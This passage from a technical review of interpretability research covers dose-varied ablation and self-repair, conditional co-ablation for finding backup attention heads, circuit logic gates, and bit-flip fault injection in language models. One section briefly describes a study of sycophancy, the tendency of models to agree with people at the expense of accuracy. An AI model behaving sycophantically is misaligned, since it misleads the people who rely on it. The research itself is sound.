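*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) examines how that response varies with the amount of damage, and challenges the idea of repair. A removal gives only two points on a component's response curve, one before and one after. These can't distinguish a component that switches on when a signal disappears from one that always responds in proportion to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the damage gradually.

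Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified factual statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The margin was the average logit of the right verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens. It was measured only on pairs where the model classified both statements correctly (478 to 598 per model).

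In each model they identified a "core" of one or two MLP neurons that accounts for 53% to 57% of the margin. Let m be the average of a core neuron's values on the two statements of a pair, and Δ its value on the partner minus its value on the statement itself. They then set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) Δ

The dose is λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 its value no longer differs between true and false, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value.

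Every ordinary ablation of the neuron corresponds to some dose λ. Suppose the neuron has the value 6 on a statement and 2 on the partner, so m = 4 and Δ = −4. Setting it to zero then gives λ = −2, which reverses the signal at twice its natural strength instead of removing it. If the values are 4.5 and 3.5, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −8. Mean ablation over equal numbers of true and false statements is neutral on average, but Ahmad and colleagues found doses as extreme as 5.1 for individual pairs. Resampling from such a set gives a dose of about 1 or about −1, depending on which kind of statement the value comes from. Uneven doses may explain part of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, although nobody has tested this on ordinary text.

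Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later part of the model contributes to the margin at each dose. They worked with directions, mostly single MLP neurons and otherwise single channels or singular directions of heads and MLPs. For a direction r:

1. Run the statement with the core at dose λ and record the margin.
2. Run the partner with its own core at dose λ and record r's activation.
3. Repeat the first run, but give r the activation from the partner's run, and record the margin again.
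4. Subtract the second margin from the first to get r's contribution, E(λ).

A positive E means r supports the right verdict. E is measured in a model whose core is already at dose λ. It is a total effect, whereas the earlier studies of self-repair measured direct effects.

Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contributions roughly follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what r contributes when the core has no signal, and the slope γ measures how strongly r depends on the core. One neuron in Mistral-7B has an own value of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. Its fitted contribution is −0.79 in the intact model, so it works against the right verdict. The contribution is −0.39 when the core's signal is removed and about 0 when the signal is reversed. Someone comparing the intact and ablated runs would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.4 and might call that repair.

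Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. A counterweight always opposes the core, so it lowers the margin while the core supports the right verdict. This opposition weakens as the core weakens, and if the core's signal is reversed strongly enough, the counterweight supports the right verdict. On this account, removing a component reduces opposition that was already there rather than recruiting anything new.

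Of 81 directions tested in layers after a core, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. A nonzero slope shows that a direction depends on the core, but not that its response is linear.

Straightness was tested by fitting each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and then running the doses ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model, with a median error of 9% of a direction's range. A component that stayed flat and then switched on abruptly would fit much worse. But joining the neighbouring measured points predicted the new ones with a quarter of the squared error, and a quadratic curve did better still. The true curves are therefore smooth and slightly bent, and the line is a good approximation.

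The weights also partly predict which directions will respond. The closer a core neuron's output direction lies to the directions that r reads, the steeper r's slope tends to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This closeness doesn't predict the slope's sign, and it predicts a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts steepness.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using circuit components that other researchers had chosen. They took name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and varied the dose for 300 pairs of sentences with the names exchanged. Seven of the ten circuit heads in the last two layers followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope at −0.89, followed by a backup name mover at −0.13. No circuit head that the change could not reach had a reliable slope. Head 11.10,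 which is a negative name mover like head 10.7, had a curved response. The response became straight when they also controlled head 10.7, which suggests that most of head 11.10's dependence on the name movers runs through head 10.7.

Head 10.7 accounts for about two thirds of the sum of the ten slopes, far more than the 39% that McDougall and colleagues attributed to both negative heads combined. The difference may arise because they removed all three name movers and counted only direct effects.

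### Does anything switch on?

Every part of a trained network is a fixed function of its input, so a removal never creates a new mechanism. The claim that compensation is only released opposition is therefore trivial unless it means that the compensating component responds gradually, or that it was already suppressing the answer before the removal. There is good evidence that the response is gradual, at least for the directions tested, but the evidence for prior suppression is mixed.

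Another Mistral neuron, which promotes words such as "incorrect", has an own value of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. By the fitted line, it contributes 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 once the core's signal is gone. Its slope makes it a counterweight, but most people would call it a backup, because it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and supports the verdict when the core can't. Component C in the introduction's made-up network is similar, because it writes 0 when A writes 2, and its output rises linearly as A's output falls to 0. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small also have negative slopes, though McDougall and colleagues found that they don't subtract much in the intact model.

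The slope is "standing" in all these cases, but the opposition to the right answer exists only in some. The two toy models of McGrath and colleagues leave out this middle case, in which a component contributes almost nothing at first and then gradually takes over.

The choice of directions limits the result further. Ahmad and colleagues picked directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and settled the list before varying any dose. This kept them from selecting directions that happened to respond, but the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays still depends on the list. In Qwen2.5-7B alone, 6,310 directions met the criterion, and the team tested 22. The method would also miss a compensator whose output doesn't translate into such words. Apart from IOI, the evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer.

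The law also covers a narrower range than real ablations do. The responses level off beyond λ = −1, and only 10 of the 68 directions stay on their lines there. Mean ablation of head 9.6 in the IOI task puts 40% of the sentence pairs outside the range from −1 to 1. Many of the most striking reversals, where a direction changes from opposing the verdict to supporting it, also lie outside that range. Ahmad and colleagues compare predicted and observed doses for 53 reversals, 32 of which require pushing a core signal past its partner's value.

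The dose study acknowledges that its results don't rule out that a component with almost no slope in the intact model might still activate after an ablation. Finding such a component requires removing others first, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does. The dose study therefore makes a strong case that much of what earlier studies called repair is a gradual response already built into the intact model, but it doesn't show that all of it is.

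### Why 4.5% and 30% can both be right

Ahmad and colleagues also report that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the change in a direction's contribution. Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30% measures something different, so the two are not directly comparable.

The 4.5% is the share of the change in a neuron's contribution that rescaling could produce, measured for one prominent neuron in each of three models, on 50 pairs per model. The 30% is the effect of rescaling on the correct token's whole logit, as a share of the removed head's direct effect. For example, if the rescaling factor S/S′ is 1.02, a logit of 10 rises by 0.2, which is 40% of a head's contribution of 0.5. The same factor changes a neuron's contribution from −0.1 to −0.102, which lowers the logit slightly when repair would require raising it.

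The interventions also differ. Rushing and Nanda removed a head's signal, which usually shortens the stream. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's value with one that points the opposite way, which often lengthened the stream at large doses. They state that their limit doesn't apply to deletion. When Gupta and colleagues deleted heads in GPT-2 XL, normalisation accounted for about 14% of the repair. Normalisation is still a real side effect of ablation, but it doesn't explain well why single neurons change from opposing an answer to supporting it.

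### Why training would produce compensation

Users never remove layers from a running model, so the ability to offset a removal seems to have no use after training. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that it helps during training. Gradient descent may occasionally break a component while adjusting it, and a network that can compensate would keep learning, as though it had a natural form of dropout. They offer no direct evidence for this, and mention superposition as another possible cause.

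Rushing and Nanda favour the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer corrects errors remaining in the residual stream's current prediction. Under this hypothesis, an early head that copies the right name into the stream also adds a signal that the name has been copied. If that head is removed, the signal is missing, and a later head with the same ability copies the name instead.

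Some of their evidence fits this hypothesis well. When they fed the backup name movers the stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names, and on ordinary text the backups sometimes do so anyway. They also added the output of a head in GPT-2 medium back to that head's input. The more they added, the less the head contributed, as expected if its output signals that the task is finished. But previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to get repaired, and chains such as the one through the S-inhibition heads are hard to describe as repeated corrections of a draft. The hypothesis probably covers only some components.

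Copy suppression improves predictions in the intact model, so it needs no such explanation. Gupta and colleagues suggest why small models would use more of it. In the four smallest Pythia models they studied, the preference for the right name rises above its final level in the middle layers and then falls, while in the two largest it peaks at the output. Suppression could correct this overshoot, with self-repair as a by-product. Overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together across training checkpoints, which fits this idea but doesn't establish it, because Gupta and colleagues didn't alter either quantity.

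*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) argues that training text with layered hidden structure leads a model to spread its predictive power redundantly over its parts, and that larger models and more complex reasoning reinforce this. The weaker repair in larger Pythia models seems to conflict with this, but both results can hold because redundancy and compensation are different. If ten heads each supply a tenth of the answer, removing one has little effect even though the other nine don't change what they write.

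## Removing several components together

Suppose heads A and B each write 1, and a later component outputs 1 if at least one of them writes 1. Removing either head alone doesn't change the output, so experiments on single heads make both look useless. Removing both lowers the output to 0. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built this case and two others into a one-layer toy transformer. In one of the others, the later component outputs 1 only if both heads write 1. In the other, it adds up what the heads write, and B writes 1.5 instead of 1.

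| x = sum of what A and B write | Output | Intact | Damage, A removed | Damage, B removed | Damage, both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough (OR) | min(x, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both heads are needed (AND) | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Contributions add up | max(0, x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

### Interactions of every order

The last column is the damage from removing both heads minus the damage from removing each one alone:

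I(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

Here D is the damage and I the interaction. With a third head, the interaction among all three is whatever the single heads and the pairs leave unexplained:

I(A, B, C) = D(A, B, C) − D(A) − D(B) − D(C) − I(A, B) − I(A, C) − I(B, C)

By the same rule, the damage from removing a set M of any size is the sum of I(T) over every non-empty subset T of M. For a single head, I is the damage from removing that head alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive this decomposition for patching. It is exact whatever the network computes, because the interaction for a set is defined as the damage left over after subtracting I for each of its smaller non-empty subsets.

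Higher-order interactions can matter even when all the lower-order ones are zero. If any one of three heads is enough for the task, removing one or two of them does no damage, but removing all three does full damage. If full damage counts as 1, the three-way interaction is 1 and every pairwise interaction is 0, so testing every pair would not reveal that the task depends on these heads.

Interactions between components can also make a harmful removal helpful. On the IOI task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than patching only the circuit's 26 heads did. So patching the other 118 heads raises the logit difference once the circuit is patched, although the circuit's faithfulness test showed that patching them in the intact model lowers it.

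### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They removed all three known name movers at once, using mean ablation, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching with those heads removed to see which heads now wrote the answer. They excluded heads that already had a role in the circuit and kept the eight others whose effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary.

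Four of the eight heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, and the last two attend mainly to "John".

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026) reports how strongly the two groups interact, using zero ablation and a single sentence template. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single removals | Joint removal | Ratio |
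|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

If each group counts as one unit, the interaction between them is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, so more than half of the joint damage appears only when both groups are removed. For random sets of the same size, the joint damage was roughly the sum of the single damages.

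This is still a long way from a pure OR. With all eleven heads gone, the model keeps about half of its logit difference, so other components must favour "Mary" as well. The direct contributions also show that the eight backups are not the only heads that respond:

| Direct contribution to the logit difference | Intact | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
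| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and that of the other heads by 1.17, so slightly less than half of the rise came from the heads that carry the label. Part of the rest presumably comes from the copy-suppression heads, which subtract less once the name movers are gone. (Whether backups are recruited or merely released is a separate argument, and joint removal doesn't settle it.)

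### How conditional co-ablation works

Wang and colleagues could find the backups because they knew what the name movers did and which two names to compare. Conditional co-ablation needs only a list of the primary heads, S. For every other head u, the experimenter takes these steps:

1. Run the intact model and record the logits.
2. Remove u alone and record the change in the logits, δ(u).
3. Remove all of S and record the logits again, as a new baseline.
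4. Remove S and u together and record the change from the new baseline, δ(u | S).
5. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second:

score(u) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u))

A head scores 0 if removing it has the same effect with and without S, however large that effect is. A backup head scores high because removing it has little effect while S is present but a much larger effect once S is removed.

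The size of a change v in the logits is its variance over the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities p:

E(v) = average over inputs of Σₜ p(t) (v(t) − v̄)²

where t runs over the tokens and v̄ is the p-weighted average of v. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a size of 0, as it should. For small changes, E is about twice the KL divergence. It takes no account of whether a change helps or hurts the right answer.

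Steps 1 and 3 are run once per prompt, and steps 2 and 4 are run once for each candidate head. GPT-2 small has 141 candidates, so each prompt needs 283 runs in addition to the intact one. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

These few runs capture interactions of every order. The difference δ(u | S) − δ(u) equals the sum of all interactions that contain u and at least one member of S. If S contains only heads a and b, for example,

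δ(u | S) − δ(u) = I(u, a) + I(u, b) + I(u, a, b)

where the interactions are now changes in the whole vector of logits. Measuring only the pairwise terms for the three name movers would take 567 runs and would miss the higher orders. The price is that conditional co-ablation returns only the total, in which opposing interactions may cancel.

### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

*Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a proof that some scores can't work, based on a very simple model:

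logits = base + [q + (1 − q) b] w

Here q is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they have been removed, b is the backup head's activation, and w is a fixed change to the logits. A second head, n, has an activation of 1, the same as the backup head, but doesn't appear in the formula.

While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. The two heads therefore have the same activation, the same effect when removed (none) and the same gradient (zero). Any score that uses only these three quantities must be the same for both heads. Once q is 0, removing the backup loses w, while removing n still loses nothing.

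The proof doesn't rule out finding backups in the intact model by comparing heads with one another. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers identified the backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation did. Ranking them by their attention to "Mary" did slightly better. Neither method removed anything, but both rely on backups resembling the name movers, so they could miss a backup that works differently.

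### How well it finds the backups

The team scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| Heads ranked by | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
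| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth in direct effect on the logit difference | 0.971 |

Most of the improvement comes from computing the gradient estimate with and without the name movers and taking the difference. This raised the estimate's score from 0.665 to 0.938.

The last row shows an older, task-specific measure, which scores higher than conditional co-ablation. It requires knowing the right and wrong names, and it closely resembles the measure that Wang and colleagues used to choose the eight backups, so its score is partly circular. The team therefore built a second reference set without removing anything, choosing five heads that attend to "Mary" and can copy names but contribute little in the intact model. On this set the two methods scored almost the same, with 0.983 for conditional co-ablation and 0.985 for the older measure.

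Because only 8 of the 141 heads are backups, a ranking with an ROC-AUC of 0.941 can still place many other heads near the top. Four of the eight backups were in the top eight, and six were in the top twenty.

Removing any three important heads might disturb the model enough to expose the same eight heads. To test this, the team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in damage, change in the output and depth. With the 16 closest matches as the primary set, the average ROC-AUC was about 0.40. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not only on how much damage their removal does. Normalisation doesn't explain the ranking either, since freezing it raised the score to 0.983.

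The top eight heads also provide some of the compensation. With the name movers removed, holding the top eight at their outputs from the intact model, so that they couldn't respond, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Holding the eight documented backups fixed lowered it by 0.57, and holding eight random heads fixed lowered it by 0.27.

A test of completeness, which compared how a circuit and the full model responded to losing the name movers, gave a less clear result. The gap between the two responses was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.24 after the team added the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation, and 0.30 for the documented circuit. But adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal (the 0.758 row) narrowed the gap to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains the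 right heads.

### Other mechanisms and other models

Nobody has labelled backup heads outside the IOI circuit, so the team had to test the method differently elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, they removed the name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads, one group at a time, using three prompt formats for each. They then measured how much each remaining head contributed to the repair by fixing its output at the value it had before the removal. The growth score correlated positively with this contribution in 11 of the 12 cases, but the rank correlation averaged only 0.12 overall and 0.03 for the duplicate-token heads.

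They also tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. In each, they removed four induction heads together with the ten heads that conditional co-ablation scored highest. This did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the same four with ten random heads. But random heads are a weak baseline. Choosing the ten heads with the largest individual effects did more damage than conditional co-ablation's choices in three of the eight models, and the layer-blocking gradient estimate of Kramár and colleagues did slightly better on average. The evidence for preferring conditional co-ablation to simpler rankings therefore comes mostly from one circuit in GPT-2 small.

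The method also requires the analyst to supply a primary set. The set doesn't have to be complete, since one of the three name movers was enough for an ROC-AUC of 0.94. Wrong members do more harm than missing ones. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.74.

### Circuits as logic gates

Chen and colleagues describe whole circuits using the three cases in the opening table, which they call OR, AND and ADDER gates. Each gate joins several connections into the same component. Their method relies on damaging and repairing connections having different effects. Damaging one connection at a time in an intact run has no effect at an OR gate, because the others are enough. Repairing one connection at a time in a damaged run has no effect at an AND gate, because the others are still broken. At an ADDER gate, both damaging and repairing a single connection have an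 effect.

They therefore run both searches and compare the results. Connections found only by the damaging search belong to AND gates, those found only by the repairing search belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both blind spots in the IOI circuit. Removing a backup name mover from an intact run understates what that head can do, because other heads already supply the name. Restoring a duplicate-token or previous-token head on its own in a damaged run has almost no effect, because these heads matter only when others are active.

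OR gates can also make the same search return different circuits. A search that tests connections one by one, and drops those that seem not to matter, will drop the first input it tests to an OR gate. The second input then becomes essential, so the search keeps it. If the search tests the two inputs in the opposite order, it keeps the other one.

To check the sorting, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. At AND gates, removing a second connection added little damage. At OR gates, removing only one did little damage. At ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

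The gates also matched the known roles of the heads. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. AND gates joined heads with different roles, such as a previous-token head and a duplicate-token head that feed an induction head. ADDER gates contributed most to the output, where the effects of the three name movers add up.

The sorting depends on how many connections each search keeps. If the damaging search keeps far more than the repairing one, many ADDER connections end up in the AND group. Chen and colleagues made both searches keep the same number to address this, but the proportions of the three gates still varied widely between search methods. The scheme also has no NOT gate, so it can't directly describe a component that writes only when another doesn't, like C in the introduction's made-up network.

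### A ratio that misleads

The results of removing components together are easy to misread when the measure of damage isn't additive. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. They had Gemma-2-9B play a person who agrees for the sake of harmony, removed pairs of attention heads, and measured the KL divergence from the output with no heads removed.

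| Heads | Sum of single removals | Joint removal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 |

Jain and colleagues call pairs with a ratio above 1 synergistic and describe those with a ratio below 1 as redundant backups for each other. But backups should have a ratio above 1, since removing two heads that cover for each other does more damage than the two separate removals combined. A ratio below 0.5 means that removing both heads did less damage than removing the more important one alone, so removing the other head must have partly undone that damage.

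Even a corrected reading would be unreliable, because for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two heads shift the logits by the same vector and their effects add. Removing both doubles the shift and quadruples the KL divergence, which gives a ratio of 2. If the two shifts are exactly opposite, the ratio is 0. Heads that don't interact can therefore have any ratio from 0 to 2, and all six pairs in the study fall in that range. Conditional co-ablation also squares the changes, but it first subtracts the logits of the run without S. If the effects add, removing u changes the logits by the same vector whether or not S is present, so the score is 0.

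### Kinds of redundancy, and the number of combinations

If removing components together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone, on an additive measure such as the logit difference, the components are redundant, but the totals don't show how. In the OR case at the start, B writes 1 whether or not A is present, and the later component needs only one of them. A backup can produce the same totals by writing more after A is removed. Recording B's output before and after A's removal shows which is happening. The backup name movers' direct contribution roughly tripled after the name movers were removed, so at least part of their redundancy comes from writing more. When heads each supply a small part of the answer, removing them together does the same damage as the sum of removing each alone.

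The number of possible sets limits how much redundancy researchers can find this way. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. The name movers and their backups total eleven heads, and there are about nine quadrillion sets of that size. Running conditional co-ablation with every possible set of three as the primary set would take about 69 million runs per prompt, even with the single removals measured only once. Llama-3.1-8B has 178 million sets of three.

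Researchers therefore have to choose which sets to try. Even the head-by-head search that found the largest gaps in the IOI circuit works only if each step makes a detectable difference. If any one of three heads is enough on its own, removing the first two changes nothing, so the search has no basis for selecting either of them.

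## Random faults: flipped bits, masked numbers and corrupted inputs

Hardware faults can strike anywhere, while circuit researchers choose which component to damage. A high-energy particle or an ageing chip can flip a bit in a number, and the program usually keeps running with the wrong value and gives no warning. Attackers can also flip bits. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, they access one row of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change.

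Engineers inject faults to learn how often the resulting errors reach the output and which parts of the computation are worth protecting. They usually choose the location at random, so they don't need a theory about which components matter.

### How far one bit can move a number

Many language models compute with 16-bit floating-point numbers. The float16 format has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f:

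value = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

Bits 0 to 9 hold the fraction f, and bits 10 to 14 hold the exponent e. The number 0.75 has e = 14 and f = 512, because 2⁻¹ × 1.5 = 0.75. Flipping bit 8, a fraction bit, adds 256 to f and changes 0.75 to 0.875. Flipping bit 14, the highest exponent bit, adds 16 to e and changes 0.75 to 49,152.

Bit 14 is 0 in every number between −2 and 2. As long as it stays 0, the number stays in that range, no matter which other bits flip. Most weights in a language model are well inside the range, so they can become huge only if bit 14 flips.

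An error of that size also affects the numbers around it. If a residual stream has 3,072 entries of about 1 and one of them becomes 49,152, RMSNorm divides every entry by about 887 instead of 1. The next component receives the damaged entry as 55 and the others as about 0.001, so it receives almost nothing else the stream held at that position.

### Faults at different stages of an answer

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) introduces LLMFI, a tool that flips a bit at a chosen place and time while a language model runs. A computation fault flips a bit in an activation just after the model computes it. A memory fault flips a bit in a weight, which stays wrong for the rest of the answer.

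LLMFI divides the model's work into three stages. The model first reads the prompt and caches the keys and values of every token so it doesn't have to recompute them. It then produces the first token of the answer, and finally the later tokens one at a time. LLMFI always picks the most likely token, so any change in the answer comes from the fault.

Huang and his co-authors tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek's 7B chat model and Google's Gemma-7B on thirteen tasks: seven sets of English questions, plus two multilingual, two mathematics and two programming tasks. They ran each question ten times per setting with one bit flipped in a random place. The table gives the accuracy lost on four of the tasks, in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

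| Fault | ARC (science questions) | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation, reading the prompt | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 2.25 |
| Computation, first token | 2.90 | 4.24 | 1.25 | 3.95 |
| Computation, later token | 0.09 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Memory, reading the prompt | 1.38 | 1.66 | 1.93 | 4.20 |
| Memory, first token | 0.49 | 0.59 | 2.20 | 5.00 |
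| Memory, later token | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

Faults during the first two stages do the most harm. On ARC and BoolQ, this is partly because the first token is the whole answer, so later faults cannot affect it. On the other two tasks, LLMFI picks a later step at random, and on HumanEval some of those steps fall after a short answer has ended. The figures for later tokens therefore probably understate the harm.

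Computation faults and memory faults differ in how many tokens they affect. A computation fault during reading damages one activation at one of many positions, and it can affect the answer only if a later token attends to the damaged keys or values. At the first token there is only one position, and the model computes the answer directly from it. A memory fault leaves a wrong weight that affects every token from then on. This is consistent with the larger losses from memory faults on GSM8K and HumanEval at every stage.

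The averages also combine many harmless flips with a few very damaging ones. When Huang and colleagues flipped bit 14 of an activation while Phi was reading BoolQ questions, accuracy fell from 84.00% to 62.79%. No other bit brought it below 80.46%. If one random flip in sixteen hits bit 14, those flips alone would lower average accuracy by 1.33 points, close to the 1.29-point loss measured for random flips at this stage.

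The number format matters for the same reason. Flipped bits did the least damage with integers, more with float16, more still with float32, and the most with bfloat16. Bfloat16 has eight exponent bits, so flipping the highest one turns 0.75 into about 2.6 × 10³⁸. Float32 has the same exponent range but 23 fraction bits instead of 7, so a random flip hits the exponent less often. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, and one flip changes it by at most about half its range.

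### Which blocks and projections are vulnerable

To see how a fault's depth affects accuracy, the team injected computation faults into one transformer block at a time, always at the first token, in the same part of the block and at the same bit. On ARC, faults in any of Phi's first 29 blocks left accuracy between 81.26% and 82.21%, compared with 80.16% to 80.39% for faults in the last three. They conclude that later blocks correct errors from earlier ones, while errors in the last blocks reach the output before anything can correct them.

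The difference is real but small. Phi scores 85.20% without faults. A fault in an early block lowers accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and one in the last three blocks lowers it by about 5, so most of the harm doesn't depend on depth. Accuracy also can't show whether later blocks removed an error or the error only shrank relative to the growing residual stream, as some of the noise experiments suggest.

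The kind of matrix multiplication made a larger difference. Phi's MLP first expands its 3,072 inputs to 16,384 numbers and then reduces the result to 3,072 again. In the last block, on BoolQ, the expanding multiplication was the least vulnerable part. Faults in the reducing one did the most harm:

| Model | No fault | Fault in the reducing projection |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | 84.00% | 76.78% |
| DeepSeek | 82.13% | 72.13% |
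| Gemma | 85.01% | 74.58% |

Huang and colleagues argue that expansion spreads an error over many numbers, while reduction concentrates it. Another possible explanation is that the reducing projection writes directly to the residual stream, whereas an error in the expanded numbers must first pass through an activation function and another matrix of mostly small weights. Comparing it with attention's output projection would help separate the two explanations, because that projection also writes to the stream but doesn't reduce the number of dimensions.

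Their protection experiment doesn't settle the question because it covers both projections. They added checksums, which detect errors in matrix multiplication, only to projections that reduce or preserve the number of dimensions. In Phi, these include the two that write to the stream. This protection prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss while covering about 31% of the matrix computation.

Faults in the stored keys and values were milder on average, lowering accuracy by between 0.23 points on ARC in DeepSeek and 0.78 in Phi, but their effect varied widely between layers. In Phi, accuracy was 82.50% with faults in layer 8's cache and 73.33% with faults in layer 9's. The pattern changed with the task and the model, so depth alone doesn't explain it.

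A fault can also land in a part of the model that isn't in use. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many MLPs, called experts. Memory faults during reading lowered the ARC score of a 42-billion-parameter Phi model of this kind by 0.66 points, compared with 1.38 for the ordinary Phi. Only 20% to 30% of the experts in the 42-billion-parameter model were active on these questions.

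### From one layer to the rest of the answer

Suppose a model has to work out how many apples remain if Ann has 3 boxes of 4 apples and eats 2. It has written "3 × 4 =" and is about to write "12". Then a bit flips in the output that block 20 of 32 adds to the residual stream at the "=" sign. The damaged entry stays in the stream and changes the logits so much that "18" has the highest logit.

The model then reads "18" as its next input. The hardware is working correctly again, but the text is now wrong, so a correct subtraction gives 16 instead of 10. Rounding differences can start the same process when two tokens are nearly tied.

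The error can also persist in the cache. Blocks 21 to 32 computed their keys and values for the "=" sign from the damaged stream, and every later token can attend to them. This can cause a later mistake even if the model wrote "12" correctly. A fault in the last block's MLP does not corrupt the token's cached keys and values, because no attention layer follows it.

A simple safeguard shows that both routes matter. Huang and colleagues had the model produce its first token twice from the same cache and start again if the two tokens differed. This detected 82.2% of the harmful computation faults and increased the time to the first token by 3.4%. Most of the faults it missed had damaged the cache, so both attempts could produce the same wrong token.

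Some tokens matter more than others to what follows. In Phi, faults at early steps of an answer were harder to recover from than faults at later ones. The team also injected 100 faults at every fourth step, from the 4th to the 64th, of the answer to a single GSM8K problem. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but fell by up to 10% at two of them. They suspect that such steps produce numbers the later reasoning depends on, rather than words like "the", but they haven't tested this systematically.

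### Tracing a fault back to its source

A wrong answer doesn't reveal where the fault is. Karamat and colleagues designed BitFlipScope to find a flipped bit in a model's weights, and its simplest version compares the faulty model with a clean copy. Both models process the same text, and after each block ℓ the method measures how far their hidden states have diverged:

d(ℓ) = 1 − cosine similarity of the clean and faulty states after block ℓ

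Before the fault, the two states agree up to numerical noise. The first block where d exceeds the level found in comparisons of clean runs is therefore the faulty one. The method flags unusually large jumps in d from one block to the next as further faults. This assumes that an existing error changes smoothly between faults, which the error recursion alone doesn't guarantee.

BitFlipScope then compares the parts inside the suspect block. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a flipped bit in block 9, the similarity was 0.85 after the block but only 0.55 at the output of the faulty projection. Comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of the weight matrices, identifies the changed matrix, so only that matrix needs a number-by-number comparison. For a 16-block model, this cuts the comparisons from 1.88 billion to 16.8 million.

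Without a clean copy, the method multiplies one block's contribution by factors from 0.6 to 1.4 and records how the loss changes. Amplifying a faulty block's contribution raises the loss sharply and weakening it lowers the loss, while the same changes to a healthy block make little difference. The method found the faulty block in all eight single-fault tests, four in the 3-billion-parameter model and four in one with 8 billion. Those tests used bits that an attack algorithm had picked as especially harmful, so they don't show how well the method would find a subtler fault.

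Programming mistakes are another source of faults. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes DEFault++, a tool that diagnoses them from measurements taken during fine-tuning. One real bug left a model's original query, key and value matrices in place after the program had switched to a merged copy. Fine-tuning then updated the originals, which the model no longer used. The program ran normally and the loss fell, but the model's behaviour didn't change.

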